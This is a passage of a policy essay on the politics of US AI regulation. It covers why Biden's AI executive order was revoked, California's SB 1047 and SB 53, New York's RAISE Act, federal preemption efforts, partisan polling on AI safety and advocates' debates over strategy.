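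They also argue that an order lasts longer if it does something hard to undo, such as moving property or releasing secrets. Presidents had revoked 21% of such orders and 30% of the rest. Setting up a task force or asking for recommendations does not count as hard to undo. Most of Biden's AI order consisted of instructions to write guidance, study a problem or coordinate, and an order like that is easy to revoke even if it is moderate.

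Party mattered less in their results than one might expect. The average order had an 11% chance of revocation in the next presidential term, and a successor from the other party raised that chance by about 4.5 percentage points. Pfiffner and Lee found almost no difference between transitions that changed the party in power and those that did not. If Trump was always going to revoke the AI order, that had more to do with Trump, or with the order, than with a long-standing habit among new presidents of revoking their predecessors' orders.

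### When a policy creates its own opponents

Eric Patashnik (2022), a political scientist at Brown University, wrote in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* that a backlash occurs when a change in policy, or an attempted change, "produces widely noticed resistance". He examined 1,932 New York Times articles on domestic policy from 1960 to 2019 that mentioned backlash, and found that most of the backlashes with a political direction were conservative. He attributed the recent growth in backlashes partly to polarization, which gives each party a reason to attack whatever the other has just done. A large regulatory initiative by a Democratic president would have been a likely target in 2023 regardless of its content.

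Patashnik's theory in *Countermobilization* (2023) has three conditions: opponents need a motive, the means to organize and an opportunity to change the policy. Opponents of Biden's AI order had all three, but the order's design could affect only their motive.

Patashnik's list of motives includes concentrated costs, threats to the status of people attached to existing arrangements, benefits for people seen as undeserving, and neglect of what voters want. Concentrated costs explain very little here. The few companies that had to report did not fight the order, while the investors and trade associations that did were worried about later rules. Voters were not strongly opposed either, since most Republicans supported safety standards and tests for AI. Status better fits the complaint about "Radical Leftwing ideas", because the civil rights provisions let Republicans say Biden was building his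 party's values into a new technology.

The order's opponents already had resources. Andreessen Horowitz had money, the trade associations had lobbyists, and the free-market think tanks had been writing about regulation for years. Their opportunity came with the election, because repealing the order took only the president's signature, as it would have for a narrower order. Opponents of the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, fought it for about a decade and never repealed it, because they needed Congress or the courts.

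In a review of *Countermobilization*, Duke political scientist Mallory SoRelle (2025) argues that Patashnik's definition of backlash may include ordinary interest-group politics, and suggests keeping the word for reactions to a loss of status. By that definition, the investors' campaign against "regulating math" was lobbying, while the attack on the order's equity provisions was closer to a backlash. An order limited to dangerous models would have avoided most of that attack.

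Patashnik's *Limiting Policy Backlash* also describes ways to prevent backlash, such as making a program more progressive only after it has become established. Biden could have signed a short order on AI security in 2023 and dealt with discrimination in a later order. Civil rights groups would have had good reason to object, since they could not be sure the second order would follow. The first order would also have had little time to become established, with an election a year away.

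An order can also last by creating supporters. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a mathematical model to show how a president can help a weak group gain enough influence to soften later opposition. The main supporters of Biden's AI order were civil rights groups, AI safety researchers and officials, who had little influence over Trump. The large AI companies had some influence but did not campaign to save the order. The China orders had supporters in both parties before Biden signed them.

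### Fifteen points or sixty-five

How much the AI order's design contributed to its repeal depends on how likely a narrower order was to be revoked. Suppose that, once Trump had won the election, the order as written had a 95% chance of revocation. Its design raised the chance by 15 percentage points if a narrower order would have had an 80% chance, but by 65 points if a narrower order would have had a 30% chance.

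The same estimates give the probability that the order's design made the difference, given that Trump revoked it. In 100 hypothetical versions of January 2025, Trump revokes the order in 95, and in 80 of those he would have revoked the narrower one too. The design mattered in the other 15, or about one in six of the revocations. If the narrower order's chance of revocation is 30% instead of 80%, the design mattered in 65 of the 95, or about two in three. The design is the likelier explanation only if that chance is below about 48%. These calculations assume that anything that would have led Trump to revoke the narrower order would also have led him to revoke the broader one.

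Taken at face value, the table fits a 30% chance of revocation better than an 80% chance. Trump fully revoked one of the five other executive orders in it. If each had an independent 80% chance of being revoked, the probability of his revoking no more than one would be less than 1%. If the chance were 30%, that probability would be 53%.

But the result reverses if the comparison includes only policies mainly about AI. Excluding the memorandum, whose status is uncertain, there are two such policies, the data center order and the chip rule, and Trump ended both. That would happen 64% of the time if each policy had an 80% chance of being ended, and 9% of the time if each had a 30% chance. The comparison cannot settle the question because its result reverses when three or four cases are removed.

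Thrower's estimates give a third answer, closer to the higher figure. They put the risk of revocation at any given moment 24% lower for foreign policy orders. If the AI order as written had a 95% chance of revocation, the same reduction would have lowered that chance to about 90%. If the order had also rested on a recent statute, the chance would have fallen to about 80%. These estimates are averages from earlier presidents and may miss whatever made Trump unusual, but they suggest that the kinds of traits Thrower measured would not have brought the risk down to 30%.

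The seven surviving orders also differ from the AI order in ways that would matter even if there were many more of them. Executive Orders 14105 and 14117 served a purpose that Trump shared, and an order on testing American companies' models could not have had all of that support. Biden signed Executive Orders 14141 and 14144 in his last week, too late for either to become a campaign issue. None of the seven was nearly as prominent as the AI order, which Trump had publicly promised to cancel.

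Prominence is the hardest of these differences to separate from design. A narrow order on AI security, announced with the same ceremony in October 2023, would probably have faced a risk of repeal closer to 80% than 30%, because Trump's complaint about censorship did not depend on what the order said. A narrow order that attracted as little attention as Executive Order 14117 might have been much safer. But Biden wanted attention for his AI policy, and the order's breadth helped him get it.

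## California's AI safety bills and the fight over state laws

On 7 February 2024, while Republicans in Congress were objecting to Executive Order 14110, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced Senate Bill 1047. The bill was close to the narrower policy that Biden might have chosen. It dealt almost entirely with catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, left out civil rights and workers, and went through an elected legislature instead of using the Defense Production Act. Much of the technology industry still fought it.

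Wiener published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023, a month before Biden signed the order, so California would probably have debated such a law in 2024 even if he hadn't signed it.

### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices, according to the final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Biden's threshold had no cost test. Under Wiener's bill, a startup would have stayed exempt if falling prices ever let it perform 10^26 operations for less than $100 million.

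Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm". Critical harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks and crimes that an AI system carried out with little human oversight. The developer could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

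If a violation of SB 1047 led to death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could fine the developer up to 10% of what it had spent on computing to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offense. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. Biden's order had asked companies only to report on their tests, so some of the opposition to SB 1047 was a response to the bill's much heavier duties.

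### Who fought it

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and other trade groups opposed the bill from the start. Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against it, as did Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had openly fought Biden's order. At least nine Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. Its supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump the month before.

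Opponents of the bill made several of the same arguments that critics had made against the order. The Chamber of Progress said that the bill would entrench the largest companies, as the attorneys general and Andreessen had said of Biden's policy. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the compute threshold would be obsolete within a year and that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. CalChamber (2024) later said that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation", a charge similar to the one the Republican platform made against the order.

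Some opponents described the bill as harsher than its text, as Cathy McMorris Rodgers had done with Biden's reporting rule. The coalition claimed that developers could never train a model because they would first have to certify it as safe, which is impossible before training. The Senate committee answered that a developer only had to determine whether it could make such a certification, and could proceed with safeguards if it could not. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection felt it had to state in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI".

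The complaints about emergency powers, censorship and "Radical Leftwing ideas" didn't obviously apply to this debate, because they depended on how Biden had written the order or on who he was. Those about innovation, incumbents and thresholds seem to arise whenever a government tries to regulate the largest models.

Both sides also used the order in their arguments. The bill's campaigners argued in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that Biden had already called for similar actions, so the bill's duties were not new. The trade groups' coalition conceded that the bill in some respects "appears in line with the goals of the federal government", but warned of a patchwork of state rules and asked California to let the federal AI Safety Institute finish its work first. These groups were evidently willing to accept Biden's policy as an alternative to Wiener's bill.

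SB 1047 is imperfect evidence of what would have happened without the order, because the order had already helped Andreessen Horowitz rally part of the industry by the time Wiener introduced the bill. But the companies that joined the fight in California had good reason to oppose the bill itself, which could have cost them far more than answering a Commerce Department survey.

### The veto

Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024. He dropped a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and perjury charges for false certifications. He also required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August. The Senate, which had passed an earlier version 32 to 1 in May, passed the amended bill 30 to 9 the next day.

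Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computation instead of by the risks of their use. He wrote that a small specialized model might be as dangerous as a large one, yet the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he added, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

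Newsom also mentioned that the AI Safety Institute was developing guidance on national security risks. Biden's administration had set up the institute around the time of the order, so federal work gave Newsom another reason to wait, as the trade groups had hoped. That reason was probably minor. He began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and many of the bill's opponents were in his own party.

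### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025, the group recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. It was the first state law specifically about the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

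SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also protects employees who report dangers. Wiener left out the ban on releasing dangerous models and the requirement that developers be able to shut models down. Before the final vote, he also removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" in *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

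New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53 and to cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| | Biden's order | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as first passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
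| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Financial test | None | Over $100 million in computing costs | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for most duties | Over $100 million in computing costs |
| Main duty | Report to the Commerce Department | Prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish and follow a safety framework | Adopt a safety framework |
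| Incident reports | None | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | Set by the DPA | 10% of computing costs, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million |

SB 53 became law because Newsom signed it, after vetoing SB 1047, and not because Wiener had won over many more legislators. The Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, almost the same result as for SB 1047. Newsom had criticized compute thresholds in his veto, yet SB 53 used the same threshold as SB 1047, so he probably cared more about the duties it triggered.

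The industry was also less united. Anthropic supported SB 53 and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Three trade groups that had opposed SB 1047 outright, including the California Chamber of Commerce, said they would drop their opposition to SB 53 if Wiener amended it. They complained that the revenue test exempted small developers of dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. This fit their 2024 argument that size is a poor measure of risk, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI safety rules crush small companies.

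Trump's repeal of the order may have helped SB 53. In 2024 opponents could argue that California should wait for federal action, but a year later there was much less federal action to expect. Anthropic wrote that it preferred federal rules but that "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington". Newsom said that the law protected residents while "pressing the federal government to act on national standards", according to MLex's *California AI safety law targeting large tech companies enacted by governor* (2025).

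### What the states took from the order

If Biden's order established lasting norms, they should appear in these laws. The clearest example is the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that SB 1047 "uses the same threshold" as the order, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept it. Wiener also copied most of Biden's definition of a large computing cluster into SB 1047, including the connections of over 100 gigabits per second.

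The European Union also set a compute threshold in its AI Act, so the idea did not depend on Biden. The EU chose 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's figure and roughly what developers had used to train the most advanced models of early 2024. Biden's order may have made the state laws milder, because without it California would probably still have used a compute threshold but might have picked the lower European one and covered more companies.

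Safety disclosure has several sources. Leading companies made promises to the White House in July 2023, and some had also published their own safety policies. Anthropic said that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and other companies already followed. Biden had asked for confidential reports to the Commerce Department, while California requires most of its disclosures to be public. The closest match to his reporting rule is a smaller provision of SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The Commerce Department had also proposed quarterly reports, but that may be a coincidence.

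Biden's reporting rule did not require companies to tell anyone when something went wrong with a frontier model. Wiener included that requirement in SB 1047, and Newsom's experts recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. The whistleblower protections also have no counterpart in Biden's rule.

Other parts of the order did not last in California. In SB 1047, Wiener extended Biden's cloud provision from foreign customers to all customers who could train a covered model, but he left it out of SB 53. California's legislators also considered the definition of AI that Biden had taken from federal law, but wrote their own based on international and NIST definitions.

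By 2025 the order's influence was indirect. The Assembly committee named SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the experts' report as the inspirations for SB 53. Biden's order influenced SB 53 through SB 1047, mostly by supplying a numerical threshold. A shared threshold makes it easier for a company to comply with several laws at once, but it is a small legacy for an order with about 150 tasks. Newsom's experts and Wiener developed most of the rest of SB 53 from company practice, European law and their own proposals.

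### Attempts to block state laws

The industry moved from fighting state AI bills to asking Congress to override state AI laws. Adam Thierer had made the same request in March 2024, when he testified against Biden's order. In May 2025, four months after Trump revoked the order, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the provision to tie it to federal broadband money.

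Republicans then divided over the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had voted for the House bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, abandoned it a day later, and proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

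The margin overstates senators' support for state AI laws. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after his deal with Blackburn collapsed. Many of the Republicans who objected were concerned about children, artists or states' rights, and Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law that restricts AI imitations of musicians' voices. Few of them were defending rules on catastrophic risk. Still, if Biden's order had turned Republicans against AI regulation in general, some of the party's best-known officials probably would not have defended such regulation less than six months after Trump revoked the order.

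Votes by California Republicans provide weaker evidence. The state Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025. The chamber had ten Republicans, so at least seven of them voted for it. But that version mainly contained whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing center. Eight senators voted against the final version, which included the disclosure rules.

Republican leaders in the House tried again in late 2025, through a provision in the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. On 11 December Trump acted without Congress and signed Executive Order 14365. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC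 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, a Republican who wanted AI laws of his own, had argued a few days earlier that an executive order cannot override state legislation. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Critics had likewise accused Biden of using his order to do what only Congress could do. Trump's position was weaker in one respect, because Biden could cite the Defense Production Act (DPA).

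Trump's order added to the pressure on states, though it did not cancel any state law by itself. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law against discrimination by algorithms. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based on giving people notice. Polis, a Democrat, had been uneasy about the original law since he signed it, so he might have weakened it even without the lawsuits.

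In July the Federal Trade Commission also used Colorado's law as its example in a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws. The Trump administration's choice of target fits the earlier evidence that Republicans objected more strongly to Biden's civil rights provisions than to safety testing.

Congress had still not settled the question by late November 2026. In March the White House had asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the draft would require the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year, a heavier duty than anything in Biden's order.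 House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group called it too weak.

Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with two of these areas. But Democrats won the House in November, and on the 19th Trahan proposed a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Under that version, Biden's threshold could remain in force in California and New York as long as their laws were stricter than the federal one.

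## Republican opinion and the dispute among AI safety advocates

Politicians, lobbyists and investors led the fight against Executive Order 14110. Some AI safety advocates believe the order also turned Republicans in general against their cause. If they are right, Republican voters should have become less willing to regulate AI after October 2023 and stayed that way. Pollsters have asked about AI regulation often enough since early 2023 to check this, at least roughly.

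### Before the order

In May 2023, Change Research surveyed more than 1,200 registered voters for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. In the resulting *Nationwide Survey* (2023), 54% wanted Congress to regulate AI swiftly, and Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers.

Two months before Biden signed the order, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to fear that the government would overregulate AI. Governing (2023) reported on an August 2023 Pew survey in which 67% of respondents worried that regulation of generative AI would not go far enough. But 39% of Republicans thought it would go too far, compared with a quarter of Democrats.

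Republicans were also, if anything, more afraid of AI than Democrats were. A user called Odd anon on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with AI safety advocates, collected two early polls. In one, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters agreed that AI might put humanity's future at risk. In the other, 31% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats were very worried about AI as a threat to human existence. Odd anon expected the right to become more concerned about AI safety than the left. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that between 2022 and 2023, Republican local policymakers shifted to majority support for regulation.

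### From support to repeal

Shortly after the signing, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, polled 1,132 registered voters. The institute reported in *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations* that 69% supported the order and 15% opposed it. Among Republicans, 64% supported it, almost the same share as among independents.

The Ipsos survey from that autumn is some evidence against the idea that the order's civil rights provisions made it unpopular. Ipsos' *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI* reports that more than 70% of both parties backed guidance to stop AI from being used to discriminate in housing and other federal programs, though Republicans were less supportive of the criminal justice measures. The parties differed more on research funding, which 60% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans wanted to increase.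 These results suggest that Republican leaders who later attacked the order's "Radical Leftwing ideas" were not simply repeating what their voters already thought.

By July 2024, 43% of Republicans wanted to repeal the order, 20 points more than the share of Democrats who did, according to *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024). If 64% of Republicans supported the order in late 2023, at most 36% opposed it then. Taken at face value, the two polls show Republican opposition growing by at least seven points in eight months, but the pollsters asked different questions, so the actual change could be smaller or larger. Trump promised to cancel the order between the two polls, and some Republicans may have been following him.

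Opposing the order did not mean opposing regulation. In the July poll, only 3% of Trump voters wanted to eliminate AI regulations entirely, compared with 5% of Biden voters. Another poll from between the order and its repeal, published by TIME, found voters in both parties willing to limit AI development for safety and national security, despite competition with China.

### After the repeal

The University of Maryland asked about the same proposal in two surveys, which provide one of the better comparisons over time. Respondents read arguments for and against a policy before judging it. In 2024, 81% wanted AI decision-making programs to pass a government test before use. In a later survey by CISSM, the university's security studies center, the figure was 79%. According to Government Technology, that survey came after Trump published his AI Action Plan in July 2025, so overall support had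 barely changed through the repeal and a year of deregulatory talk.

Other polls, each with its own questions, came from the University of Massachusetts Amherst (Cobb County Courier, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*), Vanderbilt University (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026), and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (ScienceBlog, *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*). The Daily Signal's *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order to Protect Americans* reported a poll on Trump's plans for testing AI models. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* covered an AI Policy Institute poll taken about a week after Trump signed his own order on AI.

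| Date | Reported by | What respondents supported | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Cobb County Courier | Strict regulation of AI | 54% | 66% |
| After July 2025 | CISSM | Government tests before use | 84% | 81% |
| March 2026 | Axios | Regulating AI | 61% | 56% |
| 2026 | ScienceBlog | The view that there is too little regulation | 53% | 77% |
| 7 May 2026 | The Daily Signal | Vetting of models before release | 90% of Trump voters | 79% of Harris voters |
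| 10–11 June 2026 | Fort Worth Star-Telegram | Formal review of the most advanced models | 64% | 76% |

A majority of Republicans favored regulation in all six polls. The gap between the parties ranges from 11 points in one direction to 24 in the other, depending mostly on the question. Republicans looked least enthusiastic when pollsters asked whether there was too little regulation, but in 2026 answering that question also meant judging Trump's performance. The samples and wording differ between May and June, so the fall from 90% to 64% is not evidence of a trend. A "formal review process" may also sound more bureaucratic than vetting.

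Advocacy groups commissioned several of these polls and may have chosen questions that favored their views. But news organizations got similar answers. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), from May, only 13% of Trump voters said that the federal government should stay out of regulating AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats were, but that more Republicans wanted it than opposed it, even at the risk of losing the lead to China.

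People did change whom they trusted to regulate AI. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of all adults, according to Pew Research Center. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a reversal in which Democrats had, by February 2026, become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to do so. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a daily tracking project, recorded a similar change in December 2024, when Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support. It suggests that people may support powerful technologies more when their own party governs. If so, part of the Republican distrust in 2023 was about Biden's officials and would have applied to any AI policy of his.

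### Biden's name and Trump's

Researchers could test this by describing the same AI policy to all respondents, but telling a random third that it was Biden's, another third that it was Trump's, and the rest nothing about its origin. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI. Biden's name would probably lower Republican support somewhat, since 93% of Republicans still had an unfavorable view of him in June 2026 (AI Policy Institute, 2026).

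The closest substitutes are separate polls that named Trump. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that supports AI safeguards, had Morning Consult ask 750 Republican voters in May 2026 about a plan "President Trump is considering" to test advanced systems before release. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77% supported the plan and 13% opposed it. That month the Future of Life Institute, another safety group, asked Republicans about government testing, apparently without naming Trump, and 79% were in favor. If the samples were comparable, naming Trump did not increase support, perhaps because most Republicans already liked the idea.

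A poll of Democrats has the opposite problem. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group, told all 747 respondents that Trump and some Republicans were behind a bill to stop states from regulating AI, and 71% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. The poll therefore can't show how many would have said so without hearing who was behind the bill.

Experiments on subjects other than AI suggest a limit to how much party leaders can sway their supporters. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which people learned their party's position on a policy. They followed the party much less if they also learned that lobbyists or donors had prompted the position. Republican leaders who oppose AI rules could lose influence in the same way, because a few rich investors have lobbied openly for that position.

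### Donors against voters

In May 2026 the split between Republican voters and donors became public. Trump had planned to sign an order letting companies voluntarily submit models to the government for testing. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he postponed it after David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it. Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing regime and that a later administration could make it compulsory.

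In 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers had made almost the same prediction about Biden's reporting rule. But Trump's draft came from a Republican, made testing voluntary and did not use the Defense Production Act. Some donors evidently objected to government testing itself, so a narrower Biden order would not have satisfied them.

Other Trump supporters wanted far more than Biden had required. That same week, more than 60 of them, including former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging Trump to test and approve powerful models before release. Kahn also cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that 87% of Republican voters would let the government block a model that threatened national security. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene had already sided with left-wing senators in 2025 against the proposed ban on state AI laws.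 *New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws* found that Republican voters opposed that ban by 50% to 31%.

Voters have had limited influence because few of them choose candidates based on AI safety. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht observed in early 2025 that people support safety rules when pollsters ask about them but do not rank AI safety among their top issues. A Republican politician could therefore oppose voters on this subject at little risk, but donors would notice the politician's position.

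### "Enough to create lasting Republican opposition"

AI safety advocates argued about the order's political effects in May 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where many of them discuss strategy. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, had posted *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an essay urging donors to pay for more lobbying and less research. One commenter replied that advocates had brought technical proposals to the people in power, who happened to be in the Biden administration. The commenter wrote that when the administration began carrying out some of the proposals, "that alone was enough to create lasting Republican opposition" to a subject that had been fairly neutral.

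This diagnosis implies that Republicans would keep rejecting AI safety policy for years, whoever proposed it. That fits elected officials in 2024 and 2025 fairly well. Trump repealed the order, Vice President JD Vance criticized the focus on safety at a summit in Paris, and Republican leaders tried to block state laws. It does not fit Republican voters, most of whom never turned against regulation. It also fits Trump poorly after the spring of 2026, when the White House began considering its own tests.

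What counts as "lasting" depends partly on the timescale. About two and a half years passed between Trump's promise to cancel Biden's order and his own order in June 2026. That is short for a partisan feud, but AI advanced so much in that time that an advocate could reasonably call the delay harmful. How much of the delay to blame on the advocates is less clear, since Trump's original complaint was about censorship and would have applied to almost any Biden order on AI.

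### Weak opposition

Another commenter, whom Green-Lowe called John, doubted that the opposition would last. John argued that "Republicans largely oppose whatever Biden supported, but weakly", and that a bill to protect AI whistleblowers was already attracting Republicans that week. Green-Lowe agreed and attributed the opposition to a general dislike of regulation and "a desire to publicly reject the Biden Administration and all its works". Green-Lowe reported that Republican staff in Congress were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks but were waiting to learn Trump's position.

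Events since then support this account better than the first commenter's. If it is right, Republicans should accept safety testing once Trump does, and three quarters of Republican voters backed the plan that ARI described as Trump's. Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, a newsletter essay from before Trump took office, had also argued that it was a mistake to see the party as opposed to AI safety. But Sacks's campaign shows that some influential Republicans genuinely disliked regulation, and still did after Biden left office.

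Green-Lowe thought advocates could have reduced the opposition by following his old advice to "insist that the bills you endorse have co-sponsors from both parties". He wrote that going around Congress to the White House was bound to backfire, and that the order achieved too little to justify it because companies could still release models that had done badly in tests. A participant in the thread defended the order, arguing that it made safety testing more visible and that a company that must report a danger has a strong reason to reduce it.

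These comments are in some tension with Green-Lowe's own essay, which argues that advocates do not create opposition by acting. "The opposition was always there," he wrote, and people notice it only during a fight. He counted 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, most of whom would have had jobs without any AI safety bills. Both claims can be true if companies were always going to resist but legislators could have been persuaded either way. Mike Rounds, who disliked Biden's use of the Defense Production Act but wanted legislation, is the kind of legislator Green-Lowe had in mind.

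### Partisan sooner or later

Other people in these debates think advocates had little influence either way. They argue that the two American parties look for issues to fight over, so AI would have become partisan once enough voters cared about it. In one version of the argument, this happens by 2028. On this view, advocates should keep AI out of the headlines for as long as possible and get useful laws passed while few people are watching.

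*How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of state legislators by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, gives this view some support. It combined a survey with case studies and found broad bipartisan support in the early years, even for more controversial regulation. The paper attributes this partly to the subject being so new that the parties had not yet told their members what to think. It also lists four things that can trigger a partisan split: how people define the problem, which policy tools they prefer, who takes part and which part of government handles it. Biden's order influenced at least two of these, by treating AI partly as a civil rights problem and by using an emergency law. If the paper is right, polarization was likely in time, but policymakers could bring it forward or delay it.

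So far, voters have divided less along party lines than this view suggests. AI was a prominent election issue by May 2026, when Axios (2026) compared it to a candidate on the November ballot. Yet the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a narrower partisan gap on AI regulation than on the other issues it tested, and 22% of each party thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about as well as Trump. The deeper division in 2026 was within the Republican Party, between Sacks's allies and Bannon's.

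There are signs, though, that voters are dividing by party. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research in which voters' views on how to respond to AI already followed their party. In a poll by Fox News (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Voters who agree that AI needs rules may still split over the details along long-standing party lines, and there is more than a year for that to happen before 2028.

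### Leicht on a damaged reputation

Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, accepted that AI safety had acquired "a reputation as a Biden-era instance of tech regulation". Politicians who had welcomed neutral expert advice in 2023 now asked whether the other side had wanted the same thing a year earlier. They could also look up which experts had supported California's SB 1047. Leicht thought AI safety had the disadvantages of being a Democratic cause and none of the benefits, because Republicans punished it and few Democrats defended it.

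Some advocates hoped to fix this by changing their language. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, for example, presents research on controlling AI as a national project like the race to the Moon. Leicht doubted that new wording would fool Republicans, who would recognize the same people with the same proposals, and argued that advocates had to give up some of their demands to win bipartisan support.

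In hindsight, Leicht seems to have been too pessimistic about Republicans, since by 2026 Trump had adopted government testing as a matter of national security. But Trump did so after Anthropic's Mythos model showed an unprecedented ability to help hackers, and Leicht had allowed that an alarming event could change the politics. Trump also made the tests voluntary, a less demanding policy than most advocates wanted. Leicht had expected little from Democrats too, but they went on to propose some of the strictest federal AI bills so far.

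His advice against pursuing state laws fared worse. He warned that winning in state legislatures would burden the movement with unpopular rules and give its opponents arguments to use against it. California and New York passed safety laws anyway, and the first Republican attempt to override state AI laws lost 99 to 1 in the Senate.

### Sponsors from both parties

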